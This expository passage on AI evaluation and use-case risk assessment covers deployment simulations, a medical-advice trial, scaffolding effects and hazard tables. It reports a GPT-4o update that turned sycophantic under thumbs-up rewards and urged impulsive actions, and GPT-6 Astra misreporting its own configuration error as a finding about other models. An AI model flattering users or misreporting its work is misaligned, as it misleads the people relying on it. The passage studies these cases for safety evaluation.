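When failures are rare, a test with no failures also does little to show that one model is safer than another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a test of 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would complete the test without failing about 59% of the time, and a model that fails on 1 in 2,000 would do so about 77% of the time, so a result with no failures is only weak evidence for the lower rate. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence, including attacks by skilled testers that would usually succeed against an unsafe model and fail against a safe one.

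### Traffic and harms outside the forecast

Even a large sample can omit whole groups of users. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For the main forecasts, they also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from other companies' software that connects to OpenAI's models.

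If the housing charity had built its app on one of these models, the sample would have excluded all of the app's conversations. It would also have excluded any ChatGPT conversation in which a tenant attached a lease, though it could have included one in which the tenant pasted in the text. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to how often tenants get bad summaries, even if it is accurate for the conversations it covers.

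The choice of graders further limits which failures the forecast covers. An answer falls under "fabricated facts", one of the 20 categories, only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a model misreads three months as one month, its answer would not count as fabricated and does not seem to fit any other category. The automated audit checks only for new forms of misalignment, so it might not catch an ordinary misreading either.

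The method works for any behaviour that a grader can detect, so somebody could write a grader for wrong notice periods. But each grader in the study examined only the last answer in a conversation, not whether the tenant relied on it. The simulation therefore forecasts errors and other misbehaviour rather than harm.

### Uses that emerge after release

Records of past use contain no requests for things that people could not yet do or had not thought of doing. If a chatbot gains the ability to send emails, its old conversations will not show how people use that feature. OpenAI notes that new tools, world events and the season can change what people ask, and suggests replaying the most recent conversations available. This helps with gradual changes, but the first users of a new feature will still do things that the replayed conversations did not cover.

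Use can also change while the product stays much the same. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times over the next year. An update in April 2025 made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it.

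OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to training had together caused the problem. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. These ratings were another stand-in for what users need, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead partly because a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

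In the same account, OpenAI says people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. It admits this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. OpenAI gives no figures for the change and does not claim that the change made the model sycophantic. But it probably made sycophancy more dangerous. Too much praise for a draft email may only be annoying, whereas someone who asks whether to cut off their family could act on the model's encouragement.

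Replaying recent conversations would not have been enough to catch the model's excessive agreement. By April 2025 the logs presumably included many requests for personal advice, and the users who tried the update early were making real requests of their own. But OpenAI had no measure that counted excessive agreement as an error, and its thumbs-up ratings could even count it as a success.

Personal uses are now common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's graders were checking whether the model encouraged emotional reliance, but it still did so at three times the forecast rate.

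## Test scores compared with results in actual use

Replaying old conversations can show how a new model would answer, but researchers have to watch people use the model to find out what they would do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

### A trial of medical advice

Each participant read a short description of an illness and imagined having it. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The ten scenarios covered fairly common problems, such as gallstones and pneumonia. Three doctors revised the scenarios until all three agreed on the best response to each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain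 the symptoms.

The researchers preregistered their plan and randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios, at most two per person.

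The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly. The table compares these results with how often the model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

| Model | Chose the best response, alone | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
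| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model did much worse, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the best response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If 34.5% of the people with a model had named one, that ratio would put the control group's success rate at about 48%.

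All four groups tended to choose a less urgent response than the doctors had. Underestimating urgency is probably more dangerous than overestimating it, since one of the scenarios described a type of bleeding around the brain that needs emergency treatment.

### Where the correct answers were lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, and about 69% of the time when given only a participant's messages. To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

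The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of the brain bleed in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

An even larger loss occurred because many participants left relevant conditions that the model had mentioned out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of these were right, so picking one of the model's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well.

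The lease app could lose correct answers in the same way. Suppose it gives the right notice period for 99% of complete leases, but 10% of tenants forget to photograph the page with the notice clause, and 5% of those who get a correct summary misread it. If the app never guesses the period correctly without the page, the share of tenants who end up with the right period is

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 85%

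A test on complete leases would show an error rate of 1%, but 15% of tenants would get the wrong period or none. The charity could reduce that share without changing the model, for example by having the app ask for missing pages.

The drop in performance from tests to actual use is probably smaller for leases than for medical advice. A lease contains the information the app needs, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention. Doctors interview patients partly for this reason, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot needs to be able to do the same.

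Even experts using a model can do worse than the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than either group. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone again did best.

The trial is limited because its participants were not ill. They could not describe symptoms beyond those in the text, and they did not feel the fear or urgency that might have made them more careful or more confused. The scoring of answers about conditions also favoured longer lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list. The question about the best response does not have this problem, because people could choose only one option. The gap on that question was smaller.

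The trial shows that a model can score 95% alone while its users do worse than people with a search engine. The results do not give an error rate for a medical chatbot in late 2026, because the trial took place between August and October 2024 and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too.

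### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted their results.

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 of its questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing a response in 26.

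The exam scores had little relation to the users' scores. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. If users had always scored 40 points below the exam score, the exam would still have been useful, because an assessor could have subtracted 40 points.

In the other test, a language model played the patient. It received a scenario, asked one of the three models for help and then answered the same questions as the human participants. These simulated patients chose the best response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results.

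The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients either chose the best response every time or never did. Real people given the same scenario and model often disagreed with one another.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people chose the best response only about 10 points more often. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores and real people's scores had no detectable relation. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. A simulator built from real patients' messages might do better. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids part of the problem because it uses real people's messages and simulates only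 the model's next answer and any tools.

### The software around the model

A company that builds a product on a model often adds a *scaffold*, which is software that rewrites a request, splits it into parts or sends it to the model several times. Most published safety scores come from a model without one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much these scores change when a scaffold is added.

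Gringras tested six leading models, in the versions available in February 2026, on benchmarks for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy and refusing harmless requests. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

- In *ReAct*, the model alternates between reasoning and taking actions.
- In the *multi-agent* scaffold, several instances of the model work on an answer.
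- In *map-reduce*, the software splits a question into parts, sends them to separate "workers" and has a final call to the model combine their answers.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more bad answer for every 14 questions.

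Unexpectedly, the drop occurred because the map-reduce software usually lost the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, and many of the questions were multiple-choice. In a check of 150 inputs to the splitting step, 75 contained answer options, but at most five of the inputs to any one worker did. The workers treated the question as open-ended, and the final call had to use their answers to choose between options the workers had not seen.

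This led Gringras to test the effect of answer format directly. Five models answered the same questions with and without the options.

| Benchmark | Change in score when the options were removed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.6 points |
| Social bias (BBQ) | +4.8 points |
| Recall of facts about AI | −1.0 point (could be chance) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −9.2 points |

Measured sycophancy fell by nearly 20 points when the answer options were removed, but the models did not become that much less sycophantic. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones. Gringras therefore treats these as differences in measurement. They are still large enough to matter to a company that compares a supplier's multiple-choice score with its own test of free-text answers.

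Another scaffold, which gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers, made almost no difference. When the questions had options, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with or without this scaffold. When the questions had no options, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. This supports the explanation that map-reduce lowered scores mainly by removing part of the question, though the two scaffolds also differed in other ways.

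Averages can hide large effects on particular models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The average change is a rise of 1 point, which describes neither model. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in all the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but that should not reassure a company that plans to use Opus 4.6 with map-reduce.

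The scoring rule could also change the conclusions. Gringras had planned to explore five further findings, and checked how they would have changed if a program had identified refusals by keyword. In four of the five cases, keyword scoring would have created a false finding, or reversed or exaggerated a real one.

Gringras concludes that a company needs to test each combination of model and scaffold, and should not base a release on a single combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88. The score could therefore be anywhere from useless to very good, so the result is a reason for caution but does not prove that combined scores are unreliable.

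Other products will not necessarily show the same 7.3-point drop. A lease has no answer options to lose, but software that splits a long lease into sections could separate the notice clause from the page that defines its terms. A test in which the model received the whole lease would not detect that problem. Gringras also tested only four fairly well-understood kinds of behaviour, none of which involved a model deliberately deceiving its developers. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the test, although the result for map-reduce held when Gringras left that model out.

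### Chat website, API and web search

A model can behave differently depending on how people reach it, even without an elaborate scaffold. Most people use ChatGPT through its website, which adds its own instructions and moderation. Researchers usually test OpenAI's models through its API, which other companies' software uses to connect to them.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared test scores with results in actual use for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users. They used 198 questions from BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They put each question to the website and the API, with and without web search, three times in each setting, and collected 4,812 answers within a week.

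The table gives the share of answers that were correct and the share of questions for which the three answers were not all the same.

| Benchmark and route | Correct, no search | Correct, with search | Inconsistent, no search | Inconsistent, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| BBQ, website | 79.1% | 75.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, API | 88.5% | 80.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
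| SafetyBench, website | 85.9% | 84.4% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in every row, by up to 8 points. On SafetyBench, the API scored higher without search, but the website scored higher with it. On BBQ, the API scored slightly higher both with and without search, but those differences could be due to chance.

Some disagreement between the routes is inevitable because the model does not always give the same answer twice. Encarnación and colleagues therefore compared disagreement between the routes with disagreement between repeated runs of the same route. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs disagreed on 4.3% of questions, two website runs on 8.2%, and an API run and a website run on 10.3%. So the route had an effect, but much of the disagreement would have occurred anyway.

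The two routes differed far more in their sources than in their answers. When search was on, only 4% of the web pages that either route cited in its text for a question were cited by both. An accuracy score doesn't measure this difference, because two answers that choose the same option get the same score. But the source matters to a tenant who follows a link to check their rights, since a government guide is more reliable for this than a letting agent's advertisement.

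Encarnación and colleagues also found that refusals were inconsistent, and they argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. The argument is sound, but this audit provides little evidence for it. The model refused only six times, on four BBQ questions that mentioned age, religion or race. It did not refuse any of the SafetyBench questions.

Search may well have a different effect in other uses. Many BBQ questions describe a situation and ask about the people in it, and the correct answer is often that the text does not give enough information. A web search cannot add anything useful there. If a tenant asks about a law that changed last month, search could be the only way to get the right answer, and Encarnación and colleagues cite earlier studies that found search improved accuracy. The audit covered one model, one company's website and single questions from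 users who had not logged in, so its percentages are specific to those conditions. If the housing charity's app uses the API with search turned on, the charity should test it that way rather than rely on staff trying out questions on the ChatGPT website.

### One organisation's own work

Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, while much paid work is hard to grade. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch gave these two models and four others tasks from its own work, none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee.

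Epoch had run a similar test in October with earlier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

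In that test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, although GPT-6 Astra led on the index by 169 to 166. An overall index can mislead partly because it averages over different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A software company that chose by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

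Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements on the grading sheet, and that Epoch would hand a task over to a model only at 100%. A model that met 18 of 20 requirements on every task would score 90% and still not complete any task to the required standard. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since the requirements it meets may be the easy ones.

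Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look less capable of the whole job than they are.

Epoch's results are good evidence of how well models do Epoch's own work, because the tasks were real and the graders knew what the organisation needed. They are weaker evidence about other workplaces, because chance can strongly affect results from a small set of tasks with one attempt at each, and a research group's standards for a chart or an experiment may not matter elsewhere. In October, models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on those that needed judgement. Summarising a lease is closer to the well-defined tasks, so the charity should not assume that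 its app would fail as often.

The grading sheet also does not measure harm. Fable 5.1 designed a graph too cluttered to read easily, which a designer could see at a glance. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set such a low limit on the length of their output that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who checked the individual runs could have caught this, but someone who received only the finished report probably could not.

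## How a use-case risk assessment is carried out

A use-case risk assessment has to judge whether the system's work meets a standard and work out what would happen if somebody relied on work that did not. Epoch's graders had to do only the first. The assessment should end in a decision to release the system, change it or not use it for this purpose. The usual method is *hazard analysis*, in which a team lists the hazards, rates each one and decides what to do about it.

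### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI carried out a use-case risk assessment for Codex, a GPT model further trained on public computer code. That model is long obsolete, and OpenAI has since reused its name for newer products, but later methods build on the analysis.

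The team began by testing what Codex could do, because they had little basis for predicting what harm it might cause. Engineers who analyse a train's brakes already know what brakes do and how they tend to fail, but nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, Codex coped with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It never wrote correct code for processes that run at the same time and have to coordinate. It could often write a single function but could not plan a program made of several parts. One word in the prompt often determined whether the code was correct.

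The team then looked for hazards from six sources: applications, alignment (whether the model does what the user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Under alignment, for example, they noted that Codex might add more bugs to code that already had some. Under system design, they worried that programmers would trust the model too much and stop checking its code, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel".

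Next, they rated the severity of each hazard. They considered existing severity scales insufficient for language models, so they added harms such as manipulation, discrimination and "consequential error", meaning false information that leads people or institutions into damaging decisions. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count. In shortened form, the four categories are:

- **1, catastrophic:** death or permanent total disability
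- **2, critical:** harm that puts several people in hospital, or consequential errors that affect many people
- **3, major:** injury to a few people, or consequential errors that affect a few
- **4, minor:** injury or error with no long-term harm

They used five probability levels from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment that also includes a suggested numerical range for each level. A severity number and a probability letter, such as 2C, together form the *hazard risk index*, and each index leads to one of four decisions.

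| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent (10% or more) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Review |
| B Probable (1% to 10%) | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| C Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Accept |
| D Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Accept |
| E Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Review | Review | Review | Accept |

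"Stop" means the risk is unacceptable and the company must halt operations and fix the problem immediately. "Senior decision" means the risk is undesirable and upper management must accept or reject it. "Review" means the risk is acceptable after a management review, and "accept" means it is acceptable without one.

Finally, the team listed controls for each hazard and rated the hazard again, assuming those controls were in place. They first rated biased code 2B, which means stop. With controls such as usage policies, blocks on some outputs and better training data, the rating fell to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior managers. But Khlaaf and colleagues say it is still an open question how much each control reduces a risk, so the 2C rating relied on the team's judgement.

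### A low rating based on what Codex could not do

One hazard was that somebody might use Codex to help build a weapon or an aerospace system. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write code only for narrow, tightly specified tasks. The risk was therefore acceptable after a management review.

That reason is now out of date. By late 2026, coding agents could work across whole projects and often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The probability may still be low, because this does not prove that they can write safe flight-control software, and building a weapon takes much more than code. But anyone who reused the rating would need a new argument for it. If the probability rose one level, to 1D, senior managers would have to decide whether to accept the risk, and at 1C the company would have to stop.

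Khlaaf and colleagues expected this risk to grow as the model improved, and they called for continuous testing of its abilities. Recording which new ability would make each low rating invalid would also help, because an assessor could then check a new model for those abilities first.

It is also unclear why this entry's proposed controls, which included limits on how much people could use Codex, changed the rating from 1E to 3E. The change lowers the severity from catastrophic to major, but a usage limit would slow down somebody building a weapon without making the finished weapon less deadly. Both ratings lead to a management review, so the change made no practical difference here.

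### Describing the conditions of use

Khlaaf, one of the Codex analysis's two primary authors, later criticised it in a 2023 paper, which Khlaaf posted as a preprint in June 2026 and which is also the source of some of the definitions of failure and risk above. Khlaaf argued that the six sources of hazards were too general to help assessors find hazards systematically, and that it was unclear how to repeat the analysis for all the applications of a general-purpose model.

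Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, and argues that nobody should have to assess the model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one. The approach comes from automated driving, where engineers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a system is meant to work properly. A car that can safely drive itself on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

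Khlaaf divides an operational design domain for AI into five categories. The table applies them to two invented uses of the same transcription software.

| Category | What it covers | Podcast captions | Notes of medical appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Media | Health |
| Users | Everyone with a role, including people whom the data describe | Producer, guests, audience | Doctor, patient, other staff who read the record |
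| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads | Recordings with music; caption files | Recordings with long pauses; link to patient records |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, race, disability and language | Deaf people who rely on captions | Patients whose speech is affected by a stroke |
| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Recordings, income | Patient records, staff time |

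The assessor goes through the categories and considers hazards that could arise from combinations of them. For instance, people with aphasia may pause often while speaking, and Whisper invented more text when clips contained more silence. An assessor who considered each category separately might miss the hazard created by the combination of these patients, their recordings and the link to patient records. Khlaaf gives the example of a skin cancer classifier that could miss cancers in people with darker skin because its training data included too few of them, and rates this hazard 2B.

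The "users" category also includes nine possible roles for a person who oversees the system, such as correcting errors, taking responsibility or slowing the process down. An assessment should specify which role the person has, because a doctor who is supposed to correct a draft needs time and access to the recording, and one who signs it only to take responsibility may not catch many errors.

For each hazard, the team proposes ways to reduce the risk, which become safety requirements for the system. The team puts them in place and rates every hazard again, repeating these steps until no undesirable risk remains.

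Keeping a chatbot within its operational design domain is harder than keeping a car within one. A car can use its location to detect that it has left the motorway, but a recipe chatbot has no such clear boundary when a user starts asking about chest pain. A description of the domain is still useful because developers can use it to work out what to watch for, and they have a reason to repeat the assessment if the use changes.

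### The same invented sentences in captions and medical notes

Suppose the transcription software adds an invented sentence to 1 in 200 transcripts, both for podcasts and for medical appointments. That rate, 0.5%, counts as "occasional" in the Codex table. The ratings below are hypothetical.

An invented sentence in podcast captions would usually cause only brief confusion, so its severity is minor. In medical notes, invented illnesses or medicines could lead to serious errors for many patients, so the severity is critical. Suppose the rate rises to 1 in 50, perhaps because the recordings contain more silence.

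| Transcripts with an invented sentence | Podcast captions | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (occasional) | 4C: acceptable without review | 2C: senior managers decide |
| 1 in 50 (probable) | 4B: acceptable after review | 2B: unacceptable |

The higher rate would require the podcast company to hold a management review and the clinic to stop using the software.

These severity ratings depend on the details of the use. On a podcast about unsolved crimes, an invented sentence could make a guest appear to confess to a murder. That could be a major hazard, which would be rated 3C at the lower rate and require a senior decision. An invented dose in a medical note could kill a patient. If the clinic rated all inventions by this worst case, they would be 1C even at the lower rate, and the clinic would have to stop using the model.

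The clinic might bring the rate back down to 1 in 200 by cutting long silences out of recordings before transcribing them, but it would need to test this on recordings of its own patients. If the rate did fall that far, the rating would return to 2C, and senior managers could accept the risk under the Codex table. Khlaaf's procedure would require the team to continue, because 2C is still undesirable.

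A critical hazard is acceptable after a management review only if its probability is at level E, below one in a million. By the rule of three, the clinic would need about 3 million notes without an invented sentence to be 95% confident of such a rate. It would do better to reduce the severity, for example by having doctors enter diagnoses and medicines themselves and use the software only for the rest of the note. If this lowered the hazard from critical to major, a rate below 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable after a review, and about 3,000 notes without an invented sentence would be enough to show it with the same confidence.

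### Questionnaires for finding risks

The Codex table is useful only once a team has a list of hazards. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM propose using questionnaires to find these hazards. They separate the possible sources of risk into the domain, the specific use, its context, the data, the model and the prompt. They ask people about each source at the stage when someone is likely to know the answer.

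They illustrate this with a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre:

1. The project owner describes the problem, the users and the people whom the chatbot could affect, including people who never use it. The owner also says whether outsiders with bad intentions could send it messages and see its answers.
2. Once the company has chosen a model, a data scientist checks the documentation for details such as whether the developer screened the training data for hateful content.
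3. When both the use and the model are known, somebody checks that the model's licence allows that use.

Members of the public can type anything into the chatbot and read its replies, so the questionnaire flags *prompt injection*, in which a user writes instructions that make a model misbehave. If the model's documentation does not mention screening for hateful content, Piorkowski and colleagues would also flag toxic output, because there is no evidence that the risk is absent.

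The questions came from a panel of five AI risk researchers, including one who co-wrote the paper. For five risks, the panel listed 14 conditions that would make a risk worth considering. A complete version could need far more questions, because some catalogues list hundreds of risks or more. A company could reduce this work by reusing its answers about a model when assessing another use of it.

The questionnaires identify only "potential risks", so reviewers must still decide which ones matter for the use, and how much. For example, one condition for flagging invented content is that a generative model will receive input from people. A podcast company and a clinic would both meet this condition, so the questionnaire would flag the same risk for both. Reviewers would have to tell the two cases apart using the descriptions of who uses the transcripts and who could be harmed by their errors.

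### Risk Cards

A Risk Card describes one risk and can be used for many systems. Derczynski and colleagues designed the cards to record what the risk is, who could be harmed and how, evidence that the harm is real, and an example prompt with a harmful output. One field also lists what else must happen before the output does harm, which separates an error from harm more clearly than a single rating does. In this field, a clinic's card for invented sentences might list a doctor signing the note without correcting it and somebody relying on it later.

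To assess a system, a team first writes down what the system is for, which version they are testing and how they will access it, such as through a website or an API. They select the relevant cards and decide who should do the testing. The testers for stereotypes, for instance, should include people from the groups concerned. For each card, the testers try by hand to make the system produce the harmful behaviour, and record their successes and failures.

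Derczynski and colleagues prefer manual testing because automatic checks are unreliable in some cases. A program that detects offensive language may work badly in less common languages and become outdated as usage changes. For instance, some programs flagged every message containing "toot" as profane, which caused errors on Mastodon, a social network where people used the word for a post. Testers who read the output themselves also learn how a system fails, which a summary score would hide.

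Manual testing shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. If a tester finds a prompt that produces hate speech on the fortieth try, this does not mean 1 in 40 users will see it, because the tester was trying to produce it. The clinic could use the cards to find kinds of failure, but would need a representative sample of appointments to estimate how often they occur.

### Testing the whole application

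*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more automated approach by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. This approach also starts with how the model will be used. A maker of aircraft parts may worry more about incorrect technical information than about hateful language, while the opposite may be true for the maker of a companion chatbot.

For its own chatbots, GovTech chose three broad risks: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. People may give unqualified advice more weight when it comes from a government, and political remarks could make the public service seem biased. The agency tests separately for medical, legal and financial advice so that it can skip tests that do not suit a particular chatbot. For instance, a chatbot that teaches biology would not have to refuse medical questions.

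The testers send prompts to the whole application and look only at its replies. The results therefore include the effects of the application's instructions, the documents it searches and any filters, which a test of the model alone would not cover. In a pilot with two public chatbots, the testers used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by applying templates for common attacks to the basic prompts. Another language model judged whether the chatbots refused each prompt.

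The safety score is the share of prompts that got a safe response. Goh and colleagues warn that an application with a perfect score can still carry risk. They add that one with a poor score may still be safe to release, because measures such as requiring users to log in can reduce attacks. They set no general pass mark and recommend using the first results as a baseline and reading the failures to decide whether they are tolerable.

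This method suits a public chatbot that people may try to abuse. Its score cannot be used as the probability in a risk table, because the prompts are deliberate attacks, not a sample of ordinary use. Refusal is also the wrong measure for medical transcription, where the doctor wants a complete and accurate record. But the clinic could copy the basic design by running recordings through the whole product, including any software that cuts out silence, and checking the resulting notes.

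### When the probability is a guess

None of these three methods shows how likely harm is. Khlaaf treats this as a problem for future research, and the Codex team said that numerical data were not always available. Leveson goes further in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, arguing that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy. Past records come from older designs, and even if a design stays the same, people may use it differently or in different surroundings.

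This criticism is too pessimistic about common errors. The clinic can measure how often its software invents sentences by checking a few hundred notes, and OpenAI predicted some rates of misbehaviour well by replaying conversations. The criticism is stronger for rare failures and new uses, where an assessor may have little more than an opinion.

The rating should use the probability of harm, which may differ from even an accurate error rate. The Department of Defense counts mishaps, or events that do damage, per unit of use. Suppose 2% of the clinic's notes contain an invented sentence and one in ten of those sentences leads to a wrong medical decision. The probability of harm is then 0.2%, which gives a rating of 2C. If the clinic used the 2% error rate instead, the rating would be 2B and it would have to stop. To justify 2C, the clinic would need evidence of what doctors do with the notes.

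The number of users can also change the rating. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to a death once in every 2 million conversations. This is below one in a million, so the rating is 1E, which is acceptable after a management review. But with 500 million conversations a week, 250 people would die each week. The standard also describes each probability level for a whole fleet of equipment, and says that the assessor should state the fleet's size. For the chatbot as a whole, deaths would be frequent, and the rating would be 1A. A company with a popular product should therefore state the expected number of harms as well as the probability of harm per use.

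Some methods avoid estimating probability. For software, the Department of Defense's standard begins by combining severity with how much control the software has. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs, not whether the risk is acceptable. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) similarly sorts tools in a table of autonomy and impact, which puts tools that summarise documents at a lower level than tools that write a product's requirements. An MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), replaces probability with the effectiveness of the measures against a hazard.

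An assessor can usually judge a system's autonomy more easily than its failure rate. The clinic knows whether a note goes straight into a patient's record or waits for a doctor's approval. But autonomy does not show how many patients will be harmed, since a system that acts alone may still be very reliable. These tables are therefore better for deciding how carefully to test a system than whether to release it.

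### How a risk table can rank hazards wrongly

Even with accurate probabilities, a table like the one for Codex can rank hazards incorrectly. Cox's mathematical analysis of such tables, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Much of the problem comes from grouping different values together. Suppose the clinic defines "many" patients as more than ten, and considers two faults that could add a false allergy to patients' records.

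| Fault | Patients affected | Chance per month | Rating | Expected patients per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 1.1% | 2B: stop | 0.13 |
| Second | 10 | 9% | 3B: senior decision | 0.90 |

The second fault would affect nearly seven times as many patients on average, but it gets the less urgent rating. It is about eight times as likely as the first, yet both count as "probable". The first would affect 12 patients if it occurred and the second 10, and this small difference puts them in different severity categories.

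Cox also shows that a table can do worse than random choice when the more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Omissions and inventions in AI-written notes at the University of California, Davis followed this pattern.

Two assessors can reach different ratings from the same facts. The Department of Defense defines "occasional" as 0.1% to 1%, but an example in Khlaaf extends the range to 10%. If 2% of notes contain an invented sentence, the rating is 2B under the Department's range and 2C under Khlaaf's. A clinic with a 2B rating would have to stop using the software, while senior managers at a clinic with a 2C rating could decide to continue.

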